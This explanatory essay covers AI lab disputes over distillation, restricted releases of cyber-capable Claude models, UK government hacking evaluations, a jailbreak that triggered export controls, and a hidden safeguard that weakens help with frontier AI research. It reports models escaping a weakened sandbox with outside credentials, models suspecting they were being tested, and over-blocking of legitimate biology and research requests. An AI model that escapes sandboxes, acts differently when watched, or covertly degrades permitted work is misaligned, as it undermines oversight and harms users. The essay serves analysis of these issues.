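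The National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory on 8 September. The agencies named six companies that they said had targeted versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, MeriTalk reports. China's Ministry of Commerce rejected these claims as groundless the next day. In *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, an article in the state-run Global Times, Chen and Li (2026) report that the ministry's spokesperson said developers everywhere, including American ones, use distillation, and accused Washington of a double standard. The spokesperson also threatened countermeasures if the US acted against Chinese companies.

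Distillation is common and legal in itself, as the ministry said. Anthropic had said in February that it was a legitimate method and that labs routinely distil their own models. But the ministry's answer does not address the alleged use of fake accounts, which would be hard to defend as normal practice.

### Anthropic's technical defences

In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had found a way to make distillation much harder. *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) gives early evidence that new methods reduced the data distillers collected by around 90 to 99%. Some reports say that distillers now get 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens, which restates the same result.

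Anthropic's defences against distillation concentrate on Claude's hidden reasoning. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* reports that the company restricts the movement of reasoning data between accounts, uses a two-stage classifier to block attempts to extract it, and imposes bans, usage limits and charges on people who keep trying. According to a passage quoted in *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards*, Anthropic said when it first released Fable that it would pass requests that looked like distillation to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and tell the user.

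Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* reports that Claude Fable 5.2, a later version, has Anthropic's strongest protections against distillation so far. They include "preserved thinking", which Anthropic has extended to all API accounts. A developer using a model through an API normally sends back the earlier conversation with each new request, and can alter it first. A distiller could use such edits to trick Claude into revealing its reasoning, and preserved thinking prevents this.

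Anthropic's defences against copying also affect honest customers. Anthropic warns on its help page that programs that rewrite earlier turns for legitimate reasons, such as shortening a long conversation, may need adjustment. It says its classifier wrongly flags fewer than one in 1,000 legitimate requests. Since 24 September, it has charged for some blocked requests even when Claude produced no answer, according to Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs*. The company also says it turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic from distillers. If so, the defences reduced its short-term income, though they also protected the lead that its future income depends on.

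Anthropic measured the claimed reduction itself, and it can't count campaigns it doesn't detect. It also acknowledges that it doesn't know how long the defences will hold. Distillers may have switched to other developers' models. The Information reported that DeepSeek and Moonshot had relied heavily on outputs from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to train their latest models, and sources cited in the coverage said Anthropic's restrictions had pushed them towards OpenAI. IBTimes UK warns that no public records support these allegations, and that similar outputs alone don't prove one model learned from another.

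Semafor reports that OpenAI uses software and human reviewers to look for customers who score the model's answers, try to extract its reasoning or generate large amounts of training data. But honest researchers also score answers, and many companies generate training data for models that compete with nobody. A developer therefore has to guess a customer's purpose from behaviour that may be innocent.

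### Companies that lost access

If a developer already knows that a customer is a rival, it can refuse to serve that customer without detecting any copying.

#### Windsurf and OpenAI, 2025

Windsurf made a coding tool that let programmers choose between AI models, and Claude was a popular choice. In spring 2025, news reports said that OpenAI had agreed to buy the company for about $3 billion. On 3 June, Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, said that Anthropic had cut off nearly all of Windsurf's direct access to the Claude 3 models with less than five days' notice, and that Windsurf had wanted to pay for the full capacity. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that computing power was scarce, that Anthropic wanted to save it for long-term partners, and that it would be odd for the company to sell Claude to OpenAI.

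The start-up Cognition, not OpenAI, ended up buying Windsurf in July, and Windsurf's users regained access to Claude. Anthropic's decision to restrict Windsurf's access had been commercial, since it had not claimed that Windsurf had broken its terms or that Windsurf's use of Claude was unsafe.

On 1 August 2025, *Wired* reported that Anthropic had revoked OpenAI's access to Claude. An Anthropic spokesperson said that OpenAI's technical staff had used Anthropic's coding tools before GPT-5 launched, in "direct violation" of its terms. OpenAI replied that companies across the industry test each other's models to measure progress and improve safety, and that its API remained open to Anthropic. Anthropic said it would still allow OpenAI access for benchmarking and safety tests.

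Both statements could be true, since OpenAI could have been testing Claude while some of its programmers used it to write code. Nobody published evidence that OpenAI had trained GPT-5 on Claude's answers. At the end of that month, the two companies released the results of safety tests they had run on each other's models. An exception for testing is useful because rivals can find faults that a model's developer misses, but Anthropic decides what counts as a test.

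#### Chinese-controlled companies, 2025

In September 2025, Anthropic extended its ban on selling Claude in China to Chinese-controlled companies elsewhere. The new rule covered any company more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in a country where Anthropic doesn't offer its products. Anthropic argued that such owners might have to share data with their governments or help their intelligence services. It also worried that they would use Claude for military purposes or distil it.

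An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the rule would cost the company low hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue. Zhipu, the Chinese lab now known as Z.ai, promptly advertised a plan to help Claude customers switch to its model. The rule depends only on ownership, so it also excludes companies that have never tried to copy anything. If Anthropic's later account is accurate, it did not stop determined labs, which bought access through resellers.

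#### Cursor, 2026

SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Anysphere, the maker of the coding tool Cursor, in August 2026. SpaceX had by then absorbed xAI, so Cursor belonged to one of OpenAI's competitors. On 28 August, OpenAI told SpaceX that it intended to end its contract to supply Cursor with models. It proposed a shutoff date of 12 November and said it would not provide future models.

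OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) says the company could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms. It claims that Twitter broke its contract with OpenAI after Elon Musk bought it, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI violated OpenAI's terms. According to Benzinga (2026), he testified that xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to train Grok. OpenAI had only a limited time to cancel its contract after a change of ownership, and it said its upcoming Astra model made compliance more important.

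Cursor played down the loss, saying that OpenAI's models handled only about 5% of its users' traffic. Its customers had little legal protection. The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026) notes that Europe's rules on switching between cloud services help customers who choose to leave a provider, but not those whose provider cuts them off. OpenAI did give them 76 days' notice, far more than Windsurf got.

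OpenAI did not carry out the cut-off. On 12 November, it extended Cursor's access without setting a new end date, as Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* reports. On 2 December, it announced an agreement with SpaceX to keep its models in the tool, which SpaceX had renamed Grok Build two days earlier. The deal includes the Astra models that OpenAI had planned to withhold. The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* reports that it also contains stronger protections governing how SpaceX may use the models and their outputs. SpaceX's team said it was committed to offering models from various developers.

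OpenAI has not explained what changed its mind, and neither company has published the new protections. Those protections may have addressed OpenAI's concern about Musk's companies. Clubic also repeats TechCrunch's guesses that OpenAI wanted more revenue before going public and that SpaceX hoped to rent computing power to it, but neither guess has been confirmed. The threat of a cut-off put OpenAI in a better position to ask for stricter terms, whatever it intended in August.

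### The charge of hypocrisy

AI companies trained their models on huge numbers of books, articles and web pages, mostly without asking the people who wrote them. Many of those writers see no reason to sympathise when the companies complain that someone has trained on their models. Fortune (2026) raised the question of where ordinary industry practice begins in its coverage of Anthropic's February accusation. Artzi, a Cornell professor who also works for Google DeepMind, observed "plenty of (not misplaced) schadenfreude" about the labs' talk of stolen intellectual property. Anthropic is especially open to this criticism because it had settled the authors' lawsuit over pirated books.

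The companies argue that training on published text is fair use, an American doctrine that permits some copying without permission. They say a model learns from a book to do something new, and does not replace the book. In June 2025, Judge William Alsup accepted this argument for books that Anthropic had bought, but not for the pirated copies it kept. Courts have been less willing to accept the defense when the training produces a direct competitor. In February 2025, a federal judge ruled against Ross Intelligence, which had used material from Thomson Reuters to train a rival legal research tool, and Ross appealed. A lab could argue that distillers resemble Ross more than they resemble Anthropic.

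This gives the labs a real distinction, but it doesn't help them much. The rulings are about copyright, which probably doesn't protect a model's outputs. And many authors say AI-generated text does compete with theirs.

The labs also stress that distillers lie about who they are and break terms they have accepted. Reddit sued Anthropic in June 2025, alleging that it collected users' posts in breach of Reddit's terms and continued after saying it had stopped. Anthropic disputes the claims, but if they are true, it did to Reddit much of what it accuses others of doing to Claude.

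Artzi points out that if the accusations are true, developers of open models are largely free-riding on training that the closed labs paid for. A lab that expects others to copy its model cheaply has less reason to spend billions on the next one. But writers and publishers can make the same argument about their own work, so it supports paying both them and the labs, or neither.

The safety argument holds up better, because a capability is just as dangerous if its first developer obtained training data unfairly. Anthropic claims that Z.ai extracted cyber capabilities from leading American models to develop GLM-5.3, which a US government centre assessed as the most cyber-capable open-weight model at the time. If the claim is true, distillation helped put the ability to attack computer systems into weights that anyone can download. The argument applies much less to an American rival with its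 own safeguards. In 2025, Anthropic publicly accused OpenAI of breaking Claude's terms of use, but did not argue that OpenAI would make Claude's capabilities unsafe.

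## Why was Claude Mythos Preview kept from the public, and who got it?

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not offer the model to the public. It said the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic gave access to about 50 organisations, most of which maintain important software, so that they could repair their systems before other developers had a similar model. Within weeks, a rival's model came close to matching it. In June, Anthropic released an even stronger model to everyone but blocked it from doing most cybersecurity and biology work. OpenAI later put similar limits on its own strongest model.

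### Safety frameworks and the pledge to pause

OpenAI had no written rule for withholding models when it held back GPT-2, but Anthropic adopted one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes how the policy defined capability levels and the protections each required. Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put the protections in place before a model reached the next level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original text, under which the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" in that case.

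Anthropic weakened the pledge on 24 February 2026, in version 3.0 of the policy. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes the old rule as a binary trigger: at a set level of capability, training had to stop until Anthropic was sure the model was safe. The new version allows more flexible responses, and if Anthropic lacks a significant lead over its competitors, it no longer promises to pause. One executive told TIME that it didn't make sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

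The executive had a point, since a pause by one company may only hand the lead to a less careful one. But a promise that a company can drop once it becomes hard to keep gives outsiders little assurance, as Bostrom had observed about openness. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more revisions between April and July.

OpenAI's equivalent, its Preparedness Framework, has two thresholds. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines a High capability as one that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a Critical capability as one that could open unprecedented new routes. OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before it deploys a model with High capability. For a model with Critical capability, the *Preparedness Framework* also requires safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. A group of internal safety leaders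 reviews the safeguards and makes recommendations to OpenAI's leadership, which decides.

These rules are more definite than anything OpenAI had in 2019, but the company still judges for itself whether a model has reached a threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough. A post on the forum LessWrong, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, complained that OpenAI had not yet worked out how it would respond to Critical capabilities.

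### A decision the rules did not require

Anthropic states in a footnote to its *System Card* (2026) that the decision to withhold Mythos Preview "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". Under that policy, the company assessed chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models (ones that act against their developers' intentions) and the automation of research, and judged catastrophic risk from all of these to be low. It covered cyberattacks in a separate chapter.

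The policy therefore did not cover the danger that worried Anthropic most. That is a flaw in the policy, though Anthropic deserves credit for withholding the model without having to. The gap also left outsiders with no written standard for checking the decision or telling when Anthropic should reverse it.

The policy did require Anthropic to publish a discussion of how a significantly more capable model changed its view of the risks, and Anthropic included one in the system card on 7 April, the day it announced the model. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required*, a post by a critic, argues that this was too late. Anthropic said in its announcement that many partners had already been using Mythos Preview for several weeks. Whether the discussion was late depends on whether giving a model to selected partners counts as releasing it. That question matters more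 now that labs often provide models this way.

### The evidence for withholding it

A flaw in a program is useful to an attacker only if someone can build a working attack on it, called an exploit. Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's best model before Mythos Preview, was good at finding flaws but bad at exploiting them. When Anthropic tested it on flaws the model had found in the Firefox browser, it produced a working exploit only twice in several hundred attempts. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits in the same experiment and gained partial control 29 more times.

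The test was easier than attacking someone's real browser. Anthropic used only the part of Firefox that runs programs from web pages, without the sandbox that normally keeps a compromised page away from the rest of the computer. Mozilla, Firefox's maker, had already fixed the flaws in the next version. Nearly all of the 181 successful exploits relied on the same two flaws, so they did not represent 181 different ways into Firefox. Even when Anthropic removed those two flaws, Mythos Preview did better than the earlier models. In total, it could exploit four different flaws, while Opus 4.6 could exploit only one, unreliably.

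Anthropic also had the model look for security flaws that nobody knew about. Researchers gave Mythos Preview a program and its source code on an isolated computer and let it run the program to test its ideas. It found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine remotely. It found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. It also combined several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to turn an ordinary user's access into full control of the machine.

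These discoveries are better evidence than the Firefox test, because a model can't have memorised a flaw that nobody had published. The programs' makers also confirmed and fixed these flaws. But Anthropic claimed to have found thousands of serious flaws and could describe very few, because more than 99% were still unfixed. It published cryptographic hashes of some unpublished reports. A hash is a short code computed from a document, and it changes if the document does. Once Anthropic publishes a report, anyone can check that the company already had it in April, but until then nobody can tell from the hash how serious the flaw is.

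The best available check on the larger number came from security contractors whom Anthropic hired to review 198 of the reports. They gave the same severity rating as the model in 89% of cases and were within one level of it in 98%. Carlini and colleagues calculated that if the remaining reports were equally accurate, there would be over a thousand critical flaws and thousands more of high severity.

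According to Carlini and colleagues, Mythos Preview's ability to attack software came from general improvements in programming, reasoning and working without supervision, not because Anthropic trained it specifically for that purpose. If so, a developer can't simply leave this ability out of a model meant to excel at programming. The developer has to restrict who uses the model, or detect and block dangerous requests.

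### Project Glasswing

Anthropic shared the model through a programme called Project Glasswing. Its eleven outside launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud division, the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also got access.

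Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) promised participants up to $100 million in credits for using the model. Once those ran out, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Anthropic also donated $4 million to organisations that look after open-source software, whose maintainers are often volunteers. The credits cost Anthropic less than their face value and could win it customers, so the donations are a clearer sacrifice, though much smaller.

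The contract limited partners to cybersecurity work. Anthropic monitored their requests and sorted suspicious ones into three groups: prohibited uses, such as developing computer worms; uses that could be legitimate but were very risky, such as building exploits; and common uses with some potential for harm, such as looking for flaws. It did not block any of these requests, because a defender may need to build an exploit to find out how serious a flaw is. However, it automatically blocked dangerous biology requests.

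Choosing large software makers was sensible, because when Microsoft or the Linux Foundation fixes a flaw, the fix protects many people who have never used the model. The choice also gave some of the world's richest companies the best tool first. OpenAI was not among the launch partners. According to The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*, Simon Willison said he would have liked OpenAI to be involved, because its GPT-5.4 already had a strong reputation for finding security flaws.

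Anthropic did not plan to release Mythos Preview itself to the public. It wanted eventually to offer models of the same class to everyone, once it had safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs. It planned to try new safeguards first on a less capable Opus model. Its condition for release was clearer than the one OpenAI had set for GPT-2, but Anthropic did not say how well the safeguards had to work or who would check them. It thought an independent body might be the best place for this kind of work in the medium term.

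On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and health care. The first partners had by then found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the bottleneck was now checking, reporting and repairing flaws rather than finding them. If so, the number of flaws repaired, and how quickly users install the repairs, would show the value of the head start much better than the number found.

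Anthropic also wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations and researchers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. It could hardly vet them all individually. The White House had also urged Anthropic not to broaden access, according to a late-April *Wall Street Journal* report cited in Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026).

### Tests by the UK government

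The strongest independent evidence came from the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests advanced models. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on the institute's expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025.

The institute also ran a longer test called "The Last Ones", which simulates a 32-step attack on a company's computer network, from exploring the network to taking it over. The institute estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete it. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in three of its ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

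The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* warns that the simulated network had no human defenders and lacked defensive software that real companies often use. The model also wasn't penalised for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once it had a way in, but couldn't say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended one. The finding supports Anthropic's claim that the model was a real advance, though many organisations in Project Glasswing have far better defences than the simulated company.

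At the end of April, just over three weeks after Anthropic's announcement, the institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had completed the same simulated attack in two of ten attempts. It also did better than Mythos Preview on a range of shorter exercises. Anthropic had estimated that another company would take six to eighteen months to release a model with similar cyber capabilities.

In May, the institute published results for a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts. It was also the first model to complete "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on industrial equipment that the earlier version had failed to complete. The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* now put GPT-5.5 at three of ten on "The Last Ones". Ten attempts are too few to rank the two models precisely, since equally good models could differ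 by that much by chance.

Rapid progress across the field also made a long head start unlikely. In February, the institute had estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could reliably complete was doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then both substantially exceeded this trend.

By May, Anthropic had lost much of its lead, but ordinary attackers still had no easy way to use the full abilities of Mythos Preview or GPT-5.5. OpenAI put strict limits on the public versions of GPT-5.5 and gave versions with fewer limits only to defenders it had vetted. Defenders therefore kept their head start only as long as OpenAI's safeguards held and nobody released a comparable model without safeguards. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within six to twelve months and warned that they might release them without safeguards.

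### The sceptics' case

Announcing that a model is too dangerous to release is an obvious way to attract attention, as critics had said about GPT-2. Willison called it "a great way to build buzz around a new model", but he expected Anthropic's caution was warranted this time. Anthropic also had far more evidence to show than OpenAI did in 2019.

Anthropic may also have limited the release to save computing power, though it did not give this as a reason. Judging by its price, Mythos Preview was expensive to run, and Anthropic had cited a shortage of computing power when it cut off Windsurf in 2025. A limited release could therefore have suited the company even if the model posed no danger. That would help explain why there were so few users, but not why Anthropic chose mainly organisations that maintain important software and restricted them to security work.

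Sceptics could also question how much Mythos Preview added to what attackers already had. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading Linux developer, said that AI-written security reports, mostly worthless until recently, had suddenly become good. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, was spending hours a day on such reports. The Decoder treats these accounts as independent support for Anthropic, but most of the reports presumably came from models that were already public. The accounts confirm that AI had become good at finding flaws, but they also suggest that withholding one more model would prevent less harm. Mythos Preview's larger advantage was in building exploits, and *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) says this ability was one of the main reasons for the limited release.

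#### The cost of a flaw

Carlini and colleagues put the cost of Anthropic's search of OpenBSD, about a thousand runs, at under $20,000. The run that found the old flaw cost less than $50, but they note that this figure is misleading by itself because Anthropic couldn't have known in advance which run would succeed. Searching FFmpeg several hundred times cost about $10,000.

These sums would put off a bored teenager but not a government or a successful criminal gang. The OpenBSD search also produced several dozen other findings, so the average cost per finding was probably in the hundreds of dollars, though most of those findings were less serious. Cheap searches help defenders too, but defenders have to check and repair every serious flaw, while an attacker may need only one.

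#### From flaws to attacks

Some of the best-known findings were not very useful to an attacker. The OpenBSD flaw would let an attacker crash a machine but not take it over. Carlini and colleagues did not consider the FFmpeg flaw critical and thought it would be hard to exploit. Mythos Preview also found a flaw in software that separates customers' virtual machines from each other, but failed to build a working attack from it. Outside testers reported that the model could not find a new way out of a properly configured and updated sandbox.

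However, Anthropic reports that the model, without help, wrote an attack that gave someone with no password complete control of a server running the FreeBSD operating system. It also combined four flaws in a web browser to get past both layers of protection that the Firefox test had left out. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model to look for a serious flaw overnight and had a complete, working exploit the next morning. This last result is especially relevant to a public release because it suggests the model would help people who could not otherwise carry out an attack. Anthropic has not said how often such requests failed.

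The sceptics are right that Mythos Preview could not break into every system, but the case for withholding it did not depend on that. Many organisations run old software with weak defences, and the British tests indicate that the model could attack networks like theirs. On this evidence, it was reasonable to keep the model from the public for a few months while the makers of common software fixed their products, even if Anthropic overestimated how long its lead would last.

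### Fable 5 and its suspension

On 9 June, a little over two months after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It also gave a small number of Glasswing partners the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, under the name Claude Mythos 5. In the system card for both, Anthropic called Mythos 5 the most capable model it had trained. The public thus got a stronger model than the one Anthropic had withheld in April, but without much of the new model's ability in cybersecurity and biology.

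Fable 5 relied heavily on classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check requests and answers for signs of danger. When a classifier blocked a cybersecurity request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead. Anthropic told users when this happened, so they could rephrase the request, use another tool or apply for more access.

A week before it launched Fable 5, Anthropic had written that releasing Mythos-level abilities widely would take safeguards that it and, as far as it knew, every other developer had "yet to develop". This is hard to reconcile with the release date. Anthropic had wanted safeguards that were both strong and precise, but for Fable 5 it seems to have given up precision. It set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, which left a much larger safety margin than in any earlier launch. It had also doubled the staff working on the problem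 in the month before the launch.

On 12 June, three days after Fable 5 became available, the US government placed export controls on both models. This required Anthropic to deny access to foreign nationals, even those inside the United States. The company couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by researchers at Amazon, one of the Glasswing partners. They had found a jailbreak, a way to word requests that got past Fable 5's safeguards. The model then identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic tested other models and found that many weaker ones could identify the same flaws. Every model it tried could produce the same demonstration, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7.

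If Anthropic's tests were fair, the jailbreak gave attackers nothing they couldn't already get elsewhere, and the order kept many harmless uses from the public for little benefit. But that account comes from Anthropic, which wanted its product back in use. The government could reasonably have worried that if researchers had got past the safeguards in three days, someone else might find a more dangerous way through.

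Anthropic trained another classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless programming requests. The US government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days. Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic says that the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

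The suspension showed that there was no common way to judge how bad a jailbreak is. Anthropic began drafting a scoring system with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Their proposal scores a jailbreak on four things: how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to turn the result into an attack, and how easily others can find the technique. Amazon's discovery would presumably score low on the first, because weaker models could do the same. A universal jailbreak, which unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour, would score much higher. Anthropic said at the end of June that nobody had yet found one for Fable 5.

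### The split up to version 5.2

Anthropic kept the division between Fable and Mythos in later versions but let more people through.

| Model | Who could use it | Limits on cybersecurity work |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | About 50 organisations, then about 150 more in June | Contract and monitoring, without blocking |
| Fable 5, June 2026 | The public | Classifiers, with Opus 4.8 answering blocked requests |
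| Mythos 5, June 2026 | A small number of Glasswing partners | Fewer safeguards than Fable 5 |
| Fable 5.2 | The public | Classifiers that block less often than in Fable 5.1 |
| Mythos 5.2 | Organisations in Anthropic's verification programmes, and business customers through a code-scanning product | Fewer safeguards than Fable 5.2 |

In October, Anthropic expanded its Cyber Verification Program, which lets security professionals apply for models with fewer blocks. The program has three levels of access, and existing Glasswing members moved to the level called Specialized Access. A separate Life Sciences Verification Program does the same for biologists. Fable 5.2 blocks most biology research, and Claude Opus 5 answers the blocked requests instead. A vaccine researcher may therefore have to prove who they are before getting help from Anthropic's best model.

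The case for limiting the model's use in biology is less dramatic than the case for limiting its use in cybersecurity. Anthropic found in testing that Mythos Preview might save even experts substantial time on known biological weapons. But the model was poor at devising new approaches, and in a controlled trial, every plan for a catastrophic attack that people produced with its help had critical shortcomings. Waiting for stronger evidence, such as an actual attack, would have been hard to justify, but the blocks affect many researchers because of a risk that remains uncertain.

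Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, including about 60% fewer for cybersecurity and 40% fewer for biology. Anthropic says the safeguards are just as robust. It gave only the relative change, so readers can't tell how often Fable still blocks honest users. A 55% fall could mean going from 20 blocked requests per thousand to nine, or from two to fewer than one.

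Business customers outside the verification programme can use Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security, which scans code for flaws and tracks whether the customer has fixed them. This is close to what Shevlane meant by use controls, because customers get help with one defensive task but can't instruct the model freely.

The model available to the public is now limited more by its safeguards than by its ability. In a test on 1,829 flaws that others had already published, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6%. Opus 5.5, which anyone can use in its restricted form, rediscovered 81.3% when Anthropic turned off its safeguards. But the models' training data may have included descriptions of some of these flaws, a weakness of such tests that Carlini and colleagues pointed out in April.

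### OpenAI's limits on GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI had a similar arrangement for vetted defenders, called Trusted Access. But in spring 2026, while Anthropic was keeping Mythos Preview from the public altogether, OpenAI was already offering everyone a restricted GPT-5.5. Trusted Access also covered GPT-5.4, and Axios reports that OpenAI was helping federal agencies, state and local governments and American allies to sign up.

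OpenAI had to apply the stricter half of its Preparedness Framework to its next major model, GPT-6 Astra. In August, it said it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, and it paused internal work on the model that did not meet strengthened controls, Reuters reported. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI said it was its first model at that level. The company planned to limit the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers, and began rolling out the model two days later. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. OpenAI said it would expand access and loosen the restrictions through another programme, Daybreak.

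These limits followed from a written rule, unlike Anthropic's decision in April. The rule still allowed a public release, because OpenAI could satisfy it with safeguards that OpenAI itself judged sufficient.

Vetting users does little to protect against a model that oversteps its limits without being asked. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic tested for this by putting its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox and giving them tasks, most of which they could solve only by escaping. Mythos 5 used passwords or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of cases, and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. But Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 were also more likely than any other recent Claude model to express suspicion that they were being tested, which Anthropic says makes it harder to predict how they will behave in real use.

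## Why did Anthropic limit Claude's help with AI research?

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it promised to tell users whenever it passed a cybersecurity or biology request to a weaker model. It made no such promise to people building advanced AI models, whose questions Fable was designed to answer less well than it could. AI researchers objected so strongly that Anthropic apologised and agreed to make the restriction visible within two days. It later trained Fable 5.2 to be less capable at some kinds of AI research, and in late November it had to deny that Claude was sabotaging its users' work.

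### The hidden safeguard

Anthropic disclosed the safeguard in Fable 5's 319-page system card. The safeguard targeted "frontier LLM development", meaning work on the most advanced large language models. Anthropic gave three examples: building pretraining pipelines, which prepare text and feed it to a new model; building the systems that spread training across many chips; and designing the chips.

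In the launch post, which more people were likely to read, Anthropic listed only its safeguards for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, quotes the relevant passage in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*.

*If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the system card's original wording, which Anthropic has since replaced. Under that wording, the safeguards for AI development would "not be visible to the user" and would make Fable less effective through "methods such as prompt modification, steering vectors, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning".

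Prompt modification changes the text the model receives. A developer might add an instruction to give only general advice, or rewrite the question so that it asks for less. The user sees the original question and the answer, but not the altered text.

Steering vectors change a model's internal calculations. The model represents each token of text as a long list of numbers. Researchers can record these numbers while the model processes two contrasting sets of texts, such as expert code and careless code, then subtract one set's average from the other's to get a steering vector, v. While the model writes a later answer, the developer replaces its internal numbers h with h + αv, where α sets the strength and direction of the change. If v points from careless code towards expert code, a negative α should make the model write less like an expert.

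Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small set of weights and leaves the rest unchanged. In one common version, the developer replaces a grid of weights W with W + BA, where B and A are much thinner grids. If W has 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns, it holds 100 million numbers, while B and A together might hold only 160,000. A developer can load this addition for some requests but not others.

Anthropic did not say in this passage which methods it was using or how much weaker the answers would be, but it did promise that Claude would "still respond helpfully to user requests" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). Anthropic had described weaker help, not planted errors, though many critics called the policy sabotage. The difference may be small, however. Anthropic reports that early prototypes of the safeguard caused repeated reasoning failures and apparent distress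 in the model. It says the version it launched did not increase that distress.

Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations made all the affected requests and used Claude as much as the average customer, the safeguard would apply to about 30% of their traffic. AI developers probably use Claude more than average, which would lower that share, but the affected requests could still include their most important work.

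Users had no way to check the estimate. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 curbs target China* (2026) reports that SemiAnalysis, a research firm, said Fable was degrading the firm's work on running AI models efficiently. That work was not among Anthropic's three examples. The safeguard may have affected more work than Anthropic intended, or Fable may have been bad at the task, and the firm couldn't easily tell which.

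### Did Anthropic's reasons justify secrecy?

Anthropic gave two reasons for the safeguard. The first was that recent models could speed up their own development. The second was a worry about helping other developers build systems as risky as Anthropic's own "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards", though Anthropic was uncertain how severe this risk was.

In the same system card, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, was well below the level of the company's engineers. Anthropic also had not seen AI cause a sustained doubling of its own pace of progress. The concern could still be valid, since a tool can save a rival months of work without replacing its engineers. But the evidence of danger was weaker than for cyberattacks.

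Anthropic's stated concern also did not apply to labs with safeguards as good as its own, but the restriction depended on what someone asked for, regardless of how careful they were. Anthropic had vetting programmes for security professionals and biologists, but it mentioned no similar exemption when describing the AI research safeguard.

Even if the risk justified restricting help, Anthropic did not need to hide the restriction. A rival that gets its answer from Opus 4.8 goes without the stronger model's help whether or not it knows the models were switched.

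A practical argument for hiding a safeguard is that a visible warning helps people get around it. They can reword a request until the warning disappears, and automated attacks can try thousands of versions. A hidden safeguard gives them much less feedback. But this argument applies at least as strongly to cyberattacks and biological weapons, where Anthropic chose visible warnings.

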